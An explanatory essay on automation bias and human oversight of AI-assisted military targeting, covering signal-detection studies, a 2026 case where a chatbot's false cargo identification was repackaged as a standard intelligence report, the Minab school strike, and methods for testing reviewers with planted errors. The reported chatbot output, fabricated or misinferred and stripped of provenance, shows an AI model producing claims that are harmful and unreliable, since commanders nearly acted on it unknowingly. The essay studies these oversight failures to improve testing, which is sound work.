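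People can combine evidence well in other settings. In Sorkin's project, teams of 5 to 15 people did a visual detection task, and in some conditions their efficiency was 0.8 or higher. When he replaced the other team members with simulated ones, participants still weighted the estimates almost perfectly. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* reports that people using an automated aid were much less efficient than pairs of people working together. The low scores with aids therefore probably don't reflect a general inability to weigh another source's judgment. They may have more to do with how the aid presents its answer or what people believe about machines.

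Sorkin also found that people gave slightly too much weight to sources whose components agreed with one another, even when the agreement added no information. This matters when several sensors report the same target. The operators in the F/A-18 shootdown may have made this mistake when they had matching reports from two Patriot batteries.

### Changing only the display

Once a team's score shows that information is being lost, researchers can change the display to see whether that recovers it. In a study by Entin, Entin and Serfaty (1996), described by See and colleagues, an aid marked possible targets and gave supporting information in one of three forms: the closest match from a set of known targets, that match with a confidence rating, or the three closest matches in order. People did best with the three-match display when the aid was accurate, but worst with it when the aid was inaccurate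 and raised more false alarms. Testing the displays with only one of the aids would have led a designer to the wrong conclusion about the other.

Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, found another case in which more information did not help. Graduate students searched X-ray images of luggage for weapons with a simulated detector. One display showed "Danger" or "Safe", while another added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for less certain judgments. When the detector was 90% reliable, students scored about 11% above its d′ of 2.56 with the two-message display, but only 1.87 with the four-message display. They could have matched the detector by treating "Warning" as "Danger" and "Possible safe" as "Safe", so the extra errors look like interaction failures.

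Only six students used this detector, and the display made no significant difference with less reliable detectors. In *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, Bartlett and McCarley varied how an aid presented its advice and found no effect on how much people depended on it. A new format is worth testing, but there is little reason to expect it to solve the problem by itself.

Zhou's study also did not test the students without the detector. It can show that they did worse with the four-message display than with the other, but not how much of their own skill went unused with either display.

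### What scores leave out

A d′ score summarises many decisions, so it can't show how an analyst missed a particular launcher. To find that out, investigators need a record of what she did before she answered.

In the Air Force study, volunteers could switch the boxes on and off, so a log of those clicks would show whether someone had examined the bare image before accepting a mark. A log can't show where she looked. Eye tracking can distinguish an analyst who never looked at the launcher from one who looked at it and dismissed it. The boxes may have drawn the first analyst's attention elsewhere, while the second may have needed a clearer image or better training. But eye tracking records only where the eyes point, and a person can stare at an object without recognising it.

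Interviews can reveal why people make a choice. Zhou's participants with the 70% reliable detector said they felt compelled to check every image labelled "Safe" and wanted more information from the system, even if it slowed them down. Their answers explain a cautious strategy that might look like stubbornness from the scores alone. But people may say they want things that don't help them. Fulkerson's participants were most comfortable with a moderate number of false alarms and found it disconcerting when there were very few, although they did best with only one.

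Investigators of a real incident can't calculate a d′ because they have only one decision to work from. They can still follow the logic of the procedure by recovering the algorithm's output from recordings, establishing what each screen showed, and finding out what the operator believed before and after seeing that output. The *Vincennes* investigators could do much of this. Several operators' memories of the aircraft's altitude conflicted with the tapes, which shows why recordings should come before interviews.

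Investigators can then give the reconstructed data to comparable crews in a simulator, changing the display for some. If most crews with the original display make the same mistake and most with a changed display avoid it, the display is a likely cause. The results will be less convincing if the crews know the case or expect a trick, and a simulator can't reproduce the fear of being under attack.

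### Operator error, defective design or a property of the pair?

People who agree on the measurements can still disagree about the cause. After the *Vincennes* and F/A-18 shootdowns, some officials wanted to discipline an officer, while others thought the displays or the training mattered more.

The case for operator error is strongest when comparable people with the same screen, workload and information usually get the answer right. If most of them make the same mistake, one person's carelessness is a poor explanation. Researchers can also unintentionally assume operator error in their methods. Zhou excluded a student who was less accurate than the detector, reasoning that he had probably misunderstood or ignored the instructions. But Bartlett and McCarley's students also did worse than their aid on average, so the excluded student may have shown the kind of failure that such studies are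 meant to measure.

Calling a design defective requires evidence that a different design would have worked better for its intended users. The Air Force study supports such a finding for an algorithm that often marks only clutter. The case is less clear for Bartlett and McCarley's aid, which was accurate, gave its answer plainly and came with a correct statement of its reliability.

The third view attributes the failure to the person and the aid together. Its best support comes from the experiments in which efficiency fell as the aid improved. Moderate reliance was almost ideal with one aid but wasteful with another, so it makes little sense to call this habit a defect of the person without mentioning the aid. Sorkin and Woods's result also supports this view, because the right threshold can vary with an analyst's workload.

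Whether people share the same habit can affect whether one fix will help them all. Bartlett and McCarley found that two explanations fitted their data about equally well. Either nearly everyone adjusted their response criterion too little after the aid's advice, or each person deferred to the aid at a fixed rate when they disagreed with it, with rates ranging from almost never to almost always. They preferred the first explanation because it seemed implausible that people would have no common tendency. If they are right, a change to the display or the training could help almost everyone. If the second explanation is right, telling people to trust the aid more would help some of them but make those who already follow it almost every time even less likely to catch its errors.

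Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by varying how clear the images are. People who shift their criterion will overrule the aid more often when they have seen the target clearly, while people who defer at a fixed rate will overrule it equally often either way.

People are still responsible for a failure that arises from how an analyst and an algorithm work together. Somebody chose the threshold, approved the display and decided how long to train the analysts. An analyst usually can't change any of these during a mission, and if her superiors respond to an error only by disciplining her, the next analyst will work under the same conditions.

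## The planned ship boarding and the Minab school strike, 2026

In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because an intelligence report stated that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Just before the operation, officials discovered that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. On 28 February, the first day of the war, US missiles hit a school in Minab, Iran, because a US database still listed the school as a military site. In both cases, people acted on a written claim without knowing where it came from or whether it was still true.

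There is much less public evidence about these two events than about *Vincennes* or the Patriot shootdowns, and most of it comes from unnamed officials who spoke to journalists. By late September 2026, the Pentagon had neither confirmed the boarding plan nor released its inquiry into the school strike.

### How a chatbot's answer became an intelligence report

Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the boarding plan on CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. All their sources for the event were unnamed. Four described plans to intercept the ship, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said military aircraft were already in the air.

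Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* summarises CNN's account of how the claim spread:

1. A special operations analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo.
2. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and misidentified the cargo.
3. The analyst used AI again to put the answer into a standard intelligence report, then sent it out.

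The technology's error occurred in step 2, but it is unclear what kind of error it was. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* calls it a hallucination, meaning that the chatbot made up its answer. The chatbot may instead have drawn a wrong inference from real records, for example by connecting an ambiguous item on the manifest with an unrelated message. Looking for the source is enough to expose an invented fact, because no record of it exists, but someone has to read the sources behind a wrong inference to see that they don't support the conclusion.

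CNN couldn't determine what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, according to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". A Pentagon official told a Spanish news agency that the department was committed to rigorous verification of intelligence, but declined to discuss specific reports or alleged plans, according to Europa Press' *EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia* (2026).

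### What the standard format hid

Provenance is the record of where a claim came from and what people or software did to it. When the analyst put the chatbot's answer into a standard report, the claim about the cargo stayed the same, but readers could no longer see that a chatbot had made it. According to Ynet, military decision-makers are used to treating reports in this format as reliable.

A finished report used to be indirect evidence that an analyst had read the sources, because it was hard to write one otherwise. AI can now produce a report in the same format without anyone reading the sources.

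As an invented example, suppose commanders receive 100 reports. Analysts wrote 90 of them from the sources, and 95% of those are right. The other 10 repeat chatbot answers, of which 70% are right. Overall, 92.5% of the reports are right, so commanders may not notice that anything has changed. If they have time to check only ten reports and can see which ones came from the chatbot, they will find three errors on average. If all the reports look alike, ten random checks will find an average of 0.75 errors. Showing where each report came from therefore lets commanders find four times as many errors with the same number of checks, even if the chatbot doesn't improve.

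*Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) calls the incident an apparent textbook example of automation bias. That description may fit the analyst, if the analyst accepted the chatbot's answer instead of examining the intelligence. It fits the commanders less well, because they seem not to have known that the claim came from a chatbot. They relied on a colleague's report, much as the air-warfare officer on *Vincennes* did. Training them to be more sceptical of AI would have helped little unless they could tell when they were reading its output.

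Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. In her view, AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment and harder to see its origin.

Several of CNN's sources thought younger analysts were more likely to trust AI tools without enough scrutiny, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*. Some officials also described pressure to produce intelligence faster and said the government had no single standard for verifying AI output. These are impressions, so they don't show how common such errors are.

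### What the late check did differently

Commanders had treated the report's claim as accurate and planned how to act on it. The officials who stopped the operation then examined how the report had been produced and discovered the chatbot's role and the mistake.

They also had more time than the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. A cargo ship moves slowly, and the aircraft could turn back at any point before the boarding.

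Keating notes that CNN's report doesn't explain how the error was discovered. If a rule required someone to trace the evidence before a boarding, that rule would probably catch similar errors in future, but if an official merely happened to be suspicious, the next error could go through.

The check resembles a fixed-output test, because the chatbot's answer stayed the same while officials learned more about it and changed their decision. But they learned both that a chatbot had identified the cargo and that the identification was wrong. They could have learned only that a chatbot was involved from a label on the original report. With that label, they might still have sent aircraft towards the ship while someone checked, since even an uncertain report of nuclear components is alarming.

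### Searches that only confirm a suspicion

The published accounts don't include the wording of the analyst's question to the chatbot. Asking what the ship was carrying would pose a different risk from asking for evidence that it was carrying nuclear components. A request for such evidence can produce a misleading answer even if every record the software returns is genuine.

Suppose an officer suspects that a warehouse holds missiles. She asks a system to search a year of records for supporting evidence, and it returns 1,200 items, including lorries arriving at night, guards at the gate and messages about deliveries. This looks overwhelming, but an ordinary warehouse nearby might produce 1,000 such items. What matters is how much more likely the result is if the suspicion is true than if it is false:

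odds after the search = odds before × (chance of this result if true / chance of this result if false).

Suppose the search would return more than 1,000 items for 95% of missile stores and 90% of ordinary warehouses. An officer who sees a 10% chance that a site is a missile store should raise that estimate to only about 10.5% after getting that many items, but could become almost certain by treating each item as separate confirmation.

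The items may also share an origin, and fifty reports that repeat one informant's claim are little better evidence than one. The search leaves out contrary evidence, such as invoices from the warehouse's civilian customers. The officer would learn more by asking which records would be unusual for an ordinary warehouse and which for a missile store.

Expectation may have affected how the crew of *Vincennes* perceived the data, but in this example it determines which data the officer receives. There is no public evidence that a one-sided search contributed to either 2026 event.

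### A school in a military database

Two Tomahawk cruise missiles destroyed the Minab school and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* cites two other counts. Iranian state media reported at least 168 children and 14 teachers dead, and Amnesty International counted 156 deaths, including 120 children.

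The school stood on land that had been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, an elite branch of Iran's military. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 walls separated the school from the base and it had its own entrances. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

In 2019 a US intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool, according to unnamed people cited in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). The tool was not connected to the official database used to develop targets, which dates from the 1980s and often depends on manual entries. The lack of a connection helps explain why the analyst's note never reached commanders. But US personnel reviewed the building several more times in later years,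 and nobody updated the database.

The same article cites a New York Times report that targeting officials were using imagery seven years out of date. If that figure is exact, the images dated from about 2019, when the walls and play markings were already there. Old images alone would then be a poor explanation for the strike, because someone would also have had to overlook the changes or never ask whether the military label was still correct.

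Before the war, the site was entered into Maven still mislabeled as military. Maven, now a Palantir system, combines more than 150 data inputs. The site became one of the recommended targets for the first day, according to officials involved in the Pentagon inquiry. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The officials said Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes.

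Other checks could have caught the error. US Central Command (Centcom), which carried out the strike, vetted targets before the war by assessing the intelligence behind them. Vetting is optional, so either the school was not vetted or the vetters missed the change. The Pentagon had also cut Centcom's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and no one on the team reviewed the site. It is unclear whether such a review would have raised doubts.

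### Did anyone see a warning?

Unnamed officials involved in the inquiry told reporters that some Centcom staff relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. A Palantir spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

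If staff did expect such alerts, they could have taken the absence of one as a sign that the record was sound. But a missing alert gives some reassurance only if the system checks for the problem. If Maven did not check the age of records, it was as likely to give no alert for an entry that was years out of date as for a current one. Shooters can make a similar mistake with a combat identification device when they treat a missing reply as proof that the target is an enemy.

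According to SAN's summary of CNN's July report on the strike, however, three unnamed sources said that targeting systems did carry warnings that some Iranian records were outdated, and that senior commanders approved some strikes anyway. Two of the sources said the commanders did this for expediency, and that the decision directly contributed to the school strike. US officials neither confirmed nor denied the report.

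Both accounts could be true if the warnings were in the databases but did not appear in Maven, or if commanders saw warnings that their staff did not. But the two problems require different remedies. Staff who mistook the absence of a warning for approval needed to know what the software checked. Commanders who overrode warnings already had that information, so they needed more time to review targets or a rule against striking unreviewed targets.

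Palantir has since added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the function had already caught some anomalies. Without figures for missed errors and false alarms, it is impossible to say how much reassurance staff should take when Maven flags no inconsistencies.

### Whether official findings give AI a role

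The Pentagon had not released its report on the school strike as of September 2026, so there is no published US finding that AI played a role. The statements about over-reliance on Maven come from officials familiar with the inquiry. They may reflect the report's eventual conclusions, but nobody outside the inquiry can yet check them against its evidence.

The United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that the United States had not done all it could to check whether the school was a military target, and that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime. The passages that the Los Angeles Times quoted concern verification and don't mention AI.

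The wrong database entry, the unlinked remark and the later failures to update the record could have led to the strike without any AI. Maven may have contributed by leaving less time for checks or by making staff overconfident. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September raised the broader concern that human approval may not ensure control over AI-enabled decisions.

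### Applying the fixed-output test without an image

In image recognition, an operator can often compare a label with the object on the screen. But a commander can't see nuclear components inside a ship, and a database entry that was correct when an analyst wrote it may be wrong years later. The decision also passes through many people, so the person who could have examined the evidence may not be the one who approves the operation.

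Investigators can still apply the central part of the fixed-output test by asking whether people would have decided differently if the same claim had come with more information about its origin or age.

| | Ship | School |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim that stays the same** | The cargo includes nuclear components | The building is a Revolutionary Guard facility |
| **Change to the presentation** | Show that a chatbot identified the cargo, and which records it used | Show when someone last confirmed the entry |
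| **Change to the claim or data** | Correct the chatbot's answer | Add the analyst's 2019 remark to the database |
| **Main uncertainty** | Whether commanders would have prepared to board anyway | Whether commanders had already seen and overridden a warning |

The case for an interaction failure is stronger for the ship than for the school, at least for the decision to prepare the boarding. Officials caught the error, so the eventual decision was right. For the school, the missing remark was mainly a record-keeping failure. It would also be an interaction failure if staff approved the target because they misunderstood what Maven checked.

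Researchers could test both kinds of failure by having staff review invented target files that contain known errors, and showing only half of the staff the origin and date of each claim.

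## Testing whether human oversight of targeting works

Target files with planted errors could also show whether human review improves a target list. Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets, 100 of them wrong, and a person has to approve each one before an attack. The table shows how three reviewers might handle the list.

| Reviewer | Right targets approved | Wrong targets approved | Share of approved targets that are right |
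|---|---|---|---|
| **Approves everything** | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| **Rejects 150 at random** | 765 | 85 | 90% |
| **Rejects 60 wrong and 90 right** | 810 | 40 | 95.3% |

All three reviewers comply with a rule that a human must approve every target, but only the one in the bottom row makes the approved list more accurate. Counting rejections wouldn't show this, because the reviewer who rejects targets at random also turns down 15% of the list.

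The better reviewer still rejects 90 real targets to prevent 60 wrong attacks. That is worthwhile if a wrong attack is more than 1.5 times as bad as a lost target. Attacking a school is clearly that much worse than missing an empty depot. But the trade may not be worthwhile for an air-defence crew, who could die if they reject a real missile.

### What current rules require

The main US policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, last known to have been updated in 2023. It requires reviews to ensure that the design of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allows commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. Even when a design allows this, operators may not have time to exercise that judgment. The directive also calls for realistic testing, but it doesn't set a minimum share of errors that a human reviewer must catch.

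The directive covers autonomous functions in weapon systems, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. Neither a chatbot that summarises intelligence nor a database of targets is obviously part of a weapon, so the directive may not apply to the tools involved in the ship and school cases. Tan (2026) also writes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

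The directive may already have changed. In May 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told a Senate subcommittee that it "absolutely needs updating", partly because of lessons from Iran. In June a presidential memorandum ordered an update (Constantin, 2026, *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*). The Pentagon had 90 days, according to *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, Formosa Deportiva's Spanish version of a Bloomberg report. That deadline fell in early September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version.

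*Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the same memorandum sets a goal of making AI systems reliable, robust and controllable. These are properties of the software, which can have all three even when the person checking it approves everything.

Two international texts address the reviewer more directly, and Kahn and colleagues quote both. One is the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which is not legally binding and which nearly 60 countries supported by October 2024. It urges states to train the people who use military AI or approve its use, so that they understand its limits and are less prone to automation bias. A state could claim to meet this provision by running a course, without testing whether the people who took it catch more errors.

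The other text is a provisional draft from May 2025 by government experts meeting under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. It tells states to "implement measures to detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias".

| Text | What it asks for | Evidence that review prevents errors |
|---|---|---|
| **Directive 3000.09 (2023)** | A design that allows human judgment | Realistic tests of the weapon, but no required catch rate for reviewers |
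| **Political Declaration (2023)** | Training for people who use or approve the use of AI | None in the training provision |
| **UN draft (May 2025)** | Measures to detect, correct or mitigate automation bias | Some measurement, if a state chooses to detect the bias |

The UN draft comes closest to requiring evidence that oversight works, because a state can detect automation bias only by comparing people's decisions with what they would have decided from the information alone. But the quoted wording doesn't specify a method or an acceptable result.

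It also has no legal force. The convention's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Instead, the experts have two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, and the convention decides by consensus.

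The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome. It wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people. These bans might not cover software that recommends targets to a person, so even a strong treaty might not require testing the reviewer in the example.

### Approving or monitoring

None of these texts, as described here, simply says that a person must approve every target. The Pentagon's public assurances come closer to that standard. In June 2026 an official said that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carried Bloomberg's reporting.

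The official was answering questions about a targeting doctrine that the US military had revised in April but not published. The doctrine says that humans currently initiate actions, and predicts a move towards systems in which AI initiates them "with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare may require fully autonomous systems. Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, a Russian summary of the same reporting, says the doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI output without human control.

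The difference between approving and monitoring matters most when the reviewer runs out of time. Suppose the better reviewer in the example gets through only half of the 1,000 targets, including 50 of the wrong ones, and rejects wrong and right targets at the same rates as before.

| What happens to targets nobody reviews | Right targets attacked | Wrong targets attacked |
|---|---|---|
| **No attack without approval** | 405 | 20 |
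| **Attack unless the reviewer stops it** | 855 | 70 |

When the operator runs out of time, the military misses real targets if attacks need her approval. If she only monitors, running out of time leads to 50 more wrong attacks than under the approval rule, although her judgment is equally good in both cases. Patriot crews faced the same difference when they switched from semi-automatic to automatic mode. A test of how well people approve targets is therefore poor evidence of how well they would monitor attacks.

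### What a test of oversight has to measure

Records of real operations rarely show how many errors reviewers catch, because errors among the approved targets may never be discovered. Rejected targets are even harder to assess, because often nobody follows up to establish what they were. Testers can solve both problems by preparing target files they know to be correct or incorrect and recording how often reviewers reject each kind.

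A short exercise won't contain enough errors to measure accurately how often reviewers catch them. A reviewer who catches 6 out of 10 errors could have a true catch rate from about 30% to 85%. To estimate a rate of around 60% to within 10 percentage points, testers need about 92 planted errors. They may need more if the same few people review all the files, because one person's decisions tend to be similar.

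Reviewers should see errors about as often in the test as they do at work. Making a third of the files wrong would save time, but reviewers would then expect errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. Using a realistic error rate means that more accurate software needs a longer test. If 10% of nominations are normally wrong, a test with 92 errors needs 920 files. If only 2% are wrong, it needs 4,600, which would take 230 hours at three minutes each.

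The test should also include both errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. A test with only mislabelled vehicles would cover the first kind but miss the problem that officials described at US Central Command, where staff reportedly expected Maven to warn them about old intelligence. Some files should therefore contain an outdated record with no warning, or a claim whose source is missing.

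Before the test, experts with plenty of time should try to find each planted error using only the information that reviewers will have. If they can't find an error, reviewers need better data. If the experts find it easily but most reviewers miss it, the display, the workload or the reviewers' trust in the software is a more likely cause than the data. Testers can then change one of these while keeping the nominations the same, which makes the exercise a fixed-output test.

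Tests should put reviewers under the same time pressure as the planned operation. A reviewer who needs ten minutes per target would take 167 hours to check 1,000 of them, so seven people would have to work around the clock to finish in a day. At three minutes per target, the job would take 50 hours, which is slightly more than two people could finish in a day of nonstop work. Testers could increase the pace until the approved list is no more accurate than the nominated one, to find the point at which human approval stops improving accuracy.

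The test should also include misleading context. Half the reviewers could read a warning of an imminent attack before reviewing the same files as the other half. If the warned reviewers approve more wrong targets, commanders would know to allow extra checks after such warnings. Testers also have to count the real targets these reviewers approve, so they can use d′ to distinguish a laxer response criterion from a loss of skill.

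Reviewers in an exercise know that nobody will die if they make a mistake, and they may concentrate harder because someone is watching. Planting errors among real nominations would avoid some of this, but it would be dangerous unless a separate safeguard stopped every planted target from reaching a weapon.

### Why an update calls for another test

A software update can change the value of review even if reviewers behave exactly as before. Suppose an update reduces wrong nominations from 100 to 20 in every 1,000. A reviewer who still rejects 60% of wrong targets and 10% of right ones now stops 12 wrong attacks and rejects 98 real targets. Of the targets she approves, 99.1% are right, compared with 98% without review.

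She now rejects about eight real targets for every wrong attack she prevents, up from 1.5 before the update. Depending on how bad each kind of error is, the military might want her to reject only the most doubtful cases, or to send them for a second look instead.

Reviewers may also perform differently after an update. If the reviewer trusts the new version so much that she catches only 10% of its errors, 18 wrong targets get through instead of 8. That is still fewer than the 40 before the update, so the overall record would improve even as her contribution almost disappeared. Testing only the updated software would not reveal this, or show whether the remaining errors are harder for a person to see, which could reduce her catch rate even if her trust stayed the same.

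Retesting is needed for the same reason when the displays, reviewers or operating area change. Directive 3000.09 requires further testing after changes to a weapon system, but testing whether the software still works does not measure whether people still catch its errors.

### What the Pentagon checks now

The Pentagon also has six tenets for responsible AI, set out in a 2021 memo, which stress oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. Alissa Czyz of the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional watchdog, explained in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that they are guidelines rather than rules. A project team could monitor its software's accuracy without measuring whether reviewers notice the software's errors.

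Czyz directed a GAO report, published on 14 October 2026, on how the Pentagon follows these tenets. The GAO surveyed officials responsible for 10 AI projects, including some that identify targets. Most had taken at least initial steps to apply the tenets, but four said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Without monitoring, a military is less likely to notice when a system needs retesting after an update or a move to new terrain.

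These answers are a limited guide to the rest of the Pentagon because they cover only 10 of its more than 300 AI projects, and some of those 10 were at an early stage. The reported findings are also about management, so they do not show how often reviewers catch wrong targets.

The GAO found a shortage of staff to help projects improve. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its 10 authorised positions by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). By April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible-AI plan were incomplete. The council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials from four parts of the department said more collaboration could have eased problems they had during that time.

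The GAO recommended a formal charter for the council and action on the division's staffing needs. The Pentagon agreed with both recommendations, according to Executive Gov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*, but officials had told the GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was being restructured. Three people can do little to help more than 300 projects design tests of oversight, though more staff would not guarantee better tests.

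At the House hearing on 16 September that Oliverio covered, Congress also heard the argument that approval alone is not enough. The hearing notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from human rights groups, research institutes and a university. It covers decision-support systems as well as autonomous targeting, so the hearing's scope was wide enough to include tools like Maven.

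No Pentagon official was on the list for the hearing, so it was unlikely to reveal how often military reviewers catch errors. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) proposed questions for defence officials about AI targeting and the protection of civilians. Lawmakers could ask for the results of the latest reviewer test, including the number of planted errors, the time allowed for each target and how many real targets the reviewers rejected.

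### Do trained reviewers protect anyone?

Keating describes Stanislav Petrov as the kind of person people have in mind when they call for a human in the loop. In 1983, Petrov, a Soviet officer, decided not to report an apparent US missile launch to his superiors because he correctly believed the computer's warning was false. His decision shows that a person can stop a machine's error from going further, but not how well he could tell false alarms from real ones, because an officer who disbelieved every alarm would have made the same decision.

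In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ray Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, defends human judgment by describing his own mistake. During a 2009 firefight, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all seemed to confirm that an enemy was approaching. He authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he opposes letting it make the decision. He argues that soldiers in close combat must infer people's intentions from context, and that AI cannot do this. His example is stronger evidence for giving leaders better information than for relying on their judgment, because the leader in it judged wrongly when all his sources agreed.

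He also accepts that autonomous weapons may work in less cluttered settings such as the open ocean or structured airspace. But *Vincennes* and the Patriot batteries misidentified aircraft. Although the sky has less physical clutter, a crew may know little about an aircraft beyond its track.

The West Point cadets resisted wrong advice better than the public did, though not necessarily because of their training. They had a visual guide to check the advice against. Even a well-trained reviewer can contribute much less without independent evidence.

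Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* illustrates this with a fictional case. Software intercepts a text message containing the words "launching soon", matches the phone to a man and scores how likely he is to belong to an enemy force at seven out of ten. An analyst has three minutes to review the evidence. She reads machine translations of his social media posts, looks at his contacts and movements, skips the rest and confirms the score.

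More time would help a reviewer only if it gave her access to new information. If she doesn't speak the dialect and the duty translator is unavailable, she could spend an hour on a message without discovering that its translation is wrong. A test could show whether reviewers lack time or access by giving some of them more time and others a translator.

The story is invented, so it can't show how often real reviews go this way. Accounts of real systems conflict. Keating cites reporting by +972 Magazine that Israeli personnel often served as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system for identifying suspected Hamas members, even though it was wrong as much as 10% of the time. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting, think early claims that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. They say Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted.

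Both accounts could describe a weak check. If commanders accept a score that is wrong 10% of the time, and the reviewer's job is to confirm that a person has that score, she will approve the errors whether she has twenty seconds or twenty minutes. To catch them, she would have to be free to question the score, using evidence that did not come from the same software.

### Who is responsible when the reviewer misses an error?

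Critics worry that attributing a failure to the interaction between operator and software shifts blame to the operator. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who is blamed for the failure of an automated system they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and in her analogy the operator absorbs the blame, protecting the system's reputation.

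Kahn and colleagues argue that excessive reliance on AI is more accurately described as a human error than a software fault, unless official procedures tell operators to follow its recommendations uncritically. But procedures can have the same effect without an explicit instruction. An order to review 20 targets an hour limits how critically an analyst can assess each one, even if her manual requires her to check everything.

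Statistics on human error can also mislead. Keating notes that as automation increases, total errors fall but the share attributable to humans rises. Suppose a unit used to have 80 equipment errors and 20 human ones a year, and now has 10 equipment errors and 15 human ones. People make fewer mistakes, but their share of errors has risen from 20% to 60%, and investigators who looked only at this share could conclude that operators had become the main problem.

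Test results would help an inquiry assign responsibility. If a reviewer approves an attack on a school, the log will show her name. If earlier tests showed that trained reviewers with the same display and three minutes per target miss 40% of such errors, the commander who set that pace accepted the risk in advance. If nearly all of them caught such errors, the case that she was careless is stronger. Without a test, investigators have to guess whether a careful reviewer would have caught the error.

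A known miss rate could also become an excuse if reviewers cite the 40% figure and commanders cite the reviewer's signature. Ramos's account suggests a way to separate responsibility from blame. He immediately told his commander that the decision to fire was his, although all the information he had supported it. An officer can take responsibility for a decision while investigators still look for the display, deadline or missing information that would lead the next officer to make the same decision.
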